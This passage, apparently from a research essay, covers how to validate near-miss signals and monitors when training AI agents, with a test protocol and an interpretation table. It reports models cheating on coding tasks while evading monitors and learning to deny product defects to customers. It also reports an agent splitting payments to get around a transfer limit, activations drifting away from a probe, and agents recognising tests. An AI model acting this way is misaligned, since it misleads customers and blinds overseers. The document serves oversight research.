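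A control model rewarded only for longer reasoning still cheated 64% of the time, and the monitor caught 4% of that cheating, so length does not explain the gains. In a separate test on customer support, models had learned to deny product defects. After the repair, denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant runs, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%.

Even after the repair, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the cheating on coding. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the gains persist under more training and deliberate attempts at evasion. They have not extended the method to agents that take many steps, where comparing alternative continuations would take much more compute.

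### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for checking a near-miss signal before relying on it:

1. Build a behavioural test that measures the harm itself and never affects the reward.
2. On the untrained agent, measure how well the near-miss signal predicts that harm, using the same software that will run during training.
3. Train several copies with different seeds, with and without the signal in the reward.
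4. Run a second near-miss detector on every copy, based on different evidence, and keep it out of the reward.
5. After training, repeat the behavioural test on each copy and measure again how well both detectors predict harm.

The deployment agent's behaviour could be tested in a sandbox where dummy keys open a simulated live system, which would record every unauthorised entry by any route. A count of blocked calls can't replace this test. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents on a guard's verdicts, reports attempted violations and successful attacks separately. Its rules for banking tasks allow payments requested by an attacker if the payee is already in the account's history, so a count of blocked calls would miss those payments.

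The developer should run the sandbox with the guard on and with it off, since agents may break a rule differently in each case. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a $1,000 limit on transfers. With the guard on, the agent tried to send $2,000 at once and failed. With it off, the agent made two transfers of $1,000, which broke the policy although each was within the limit.

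The test also needs varied situations, because an agent can behave safely by accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, an untrained model got a near-perfect safety score for not resisting shutdown. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

With only a few seeds, a developer can easily miss a failure. If a third of training runs end badly, three runs will all look fine about 30% of the time, and ten runs less than 2% of the time. Even ten good runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer should report each run separately, because an average can differ from every individual run, as it would for Zhou and Tao's.

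The fresh check in the last step also has to include runs that the signal did not flag, because evasion would be hidden there. If 300 unflagged sandbox runs contain no harm, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate of harm among such runs is below 1%. For signals in the agent's reasoning, developers can reuse most of OpenAI's test sets and the code for its main measure, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

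A weak check can miss a serious decline. OpenAI examined models whose reasoning had accidentally been visible to a grader during training, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, replied that the evidence ruled out a huge effect but not substantial damage. The grader's response to the reasoning might have been too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect but strong enough to change the model.

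With both sets of measurements, a developer can interpret a change in the count:

| Near-miss count | Harm in the sandbox | Share of harmful runs flagged | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | The agent is safer and the signal still works |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The agent is safer, but the signal may miss a relapse |
| Falls | Steady | Falls | The agent has learned to avoid the signal |
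| Falls | Steady | Steady | Only the false alarms have fallen |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The agent is safer and its remaining violations are easier to detect |

The case in the second row has already occurred. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from their own coding environment, and it suppressed cheating in new training runs. But the models' activations still shifted away from the probe, about as much as they did with the weaker probe that failed. A developer in that position could keep the agent but would need a new monitor.

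Training directly on a good behavioural test and ignoring near misses would be sensible for Zhou and Tao's coding problems, where the hidden tests need few resources to run. A realistic copy of a live system needs far more, covers only the hazards that somebody has built into it, and stops being an independent check once it determines the reward. It is reasonable to use the copy on a sample of runs and near misses on the rest.

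An agent may behave well in the sandbox because it has learned to recognise tests, as in Langlois and Everitt's example, and more sandbox runs cannot rule this out. The second detector is therefore most useful after release, when the agent is doing real tasks. If this detector starts to find near misses that the first no longer records, the developer should repeat the behavioural test before training the agent further.
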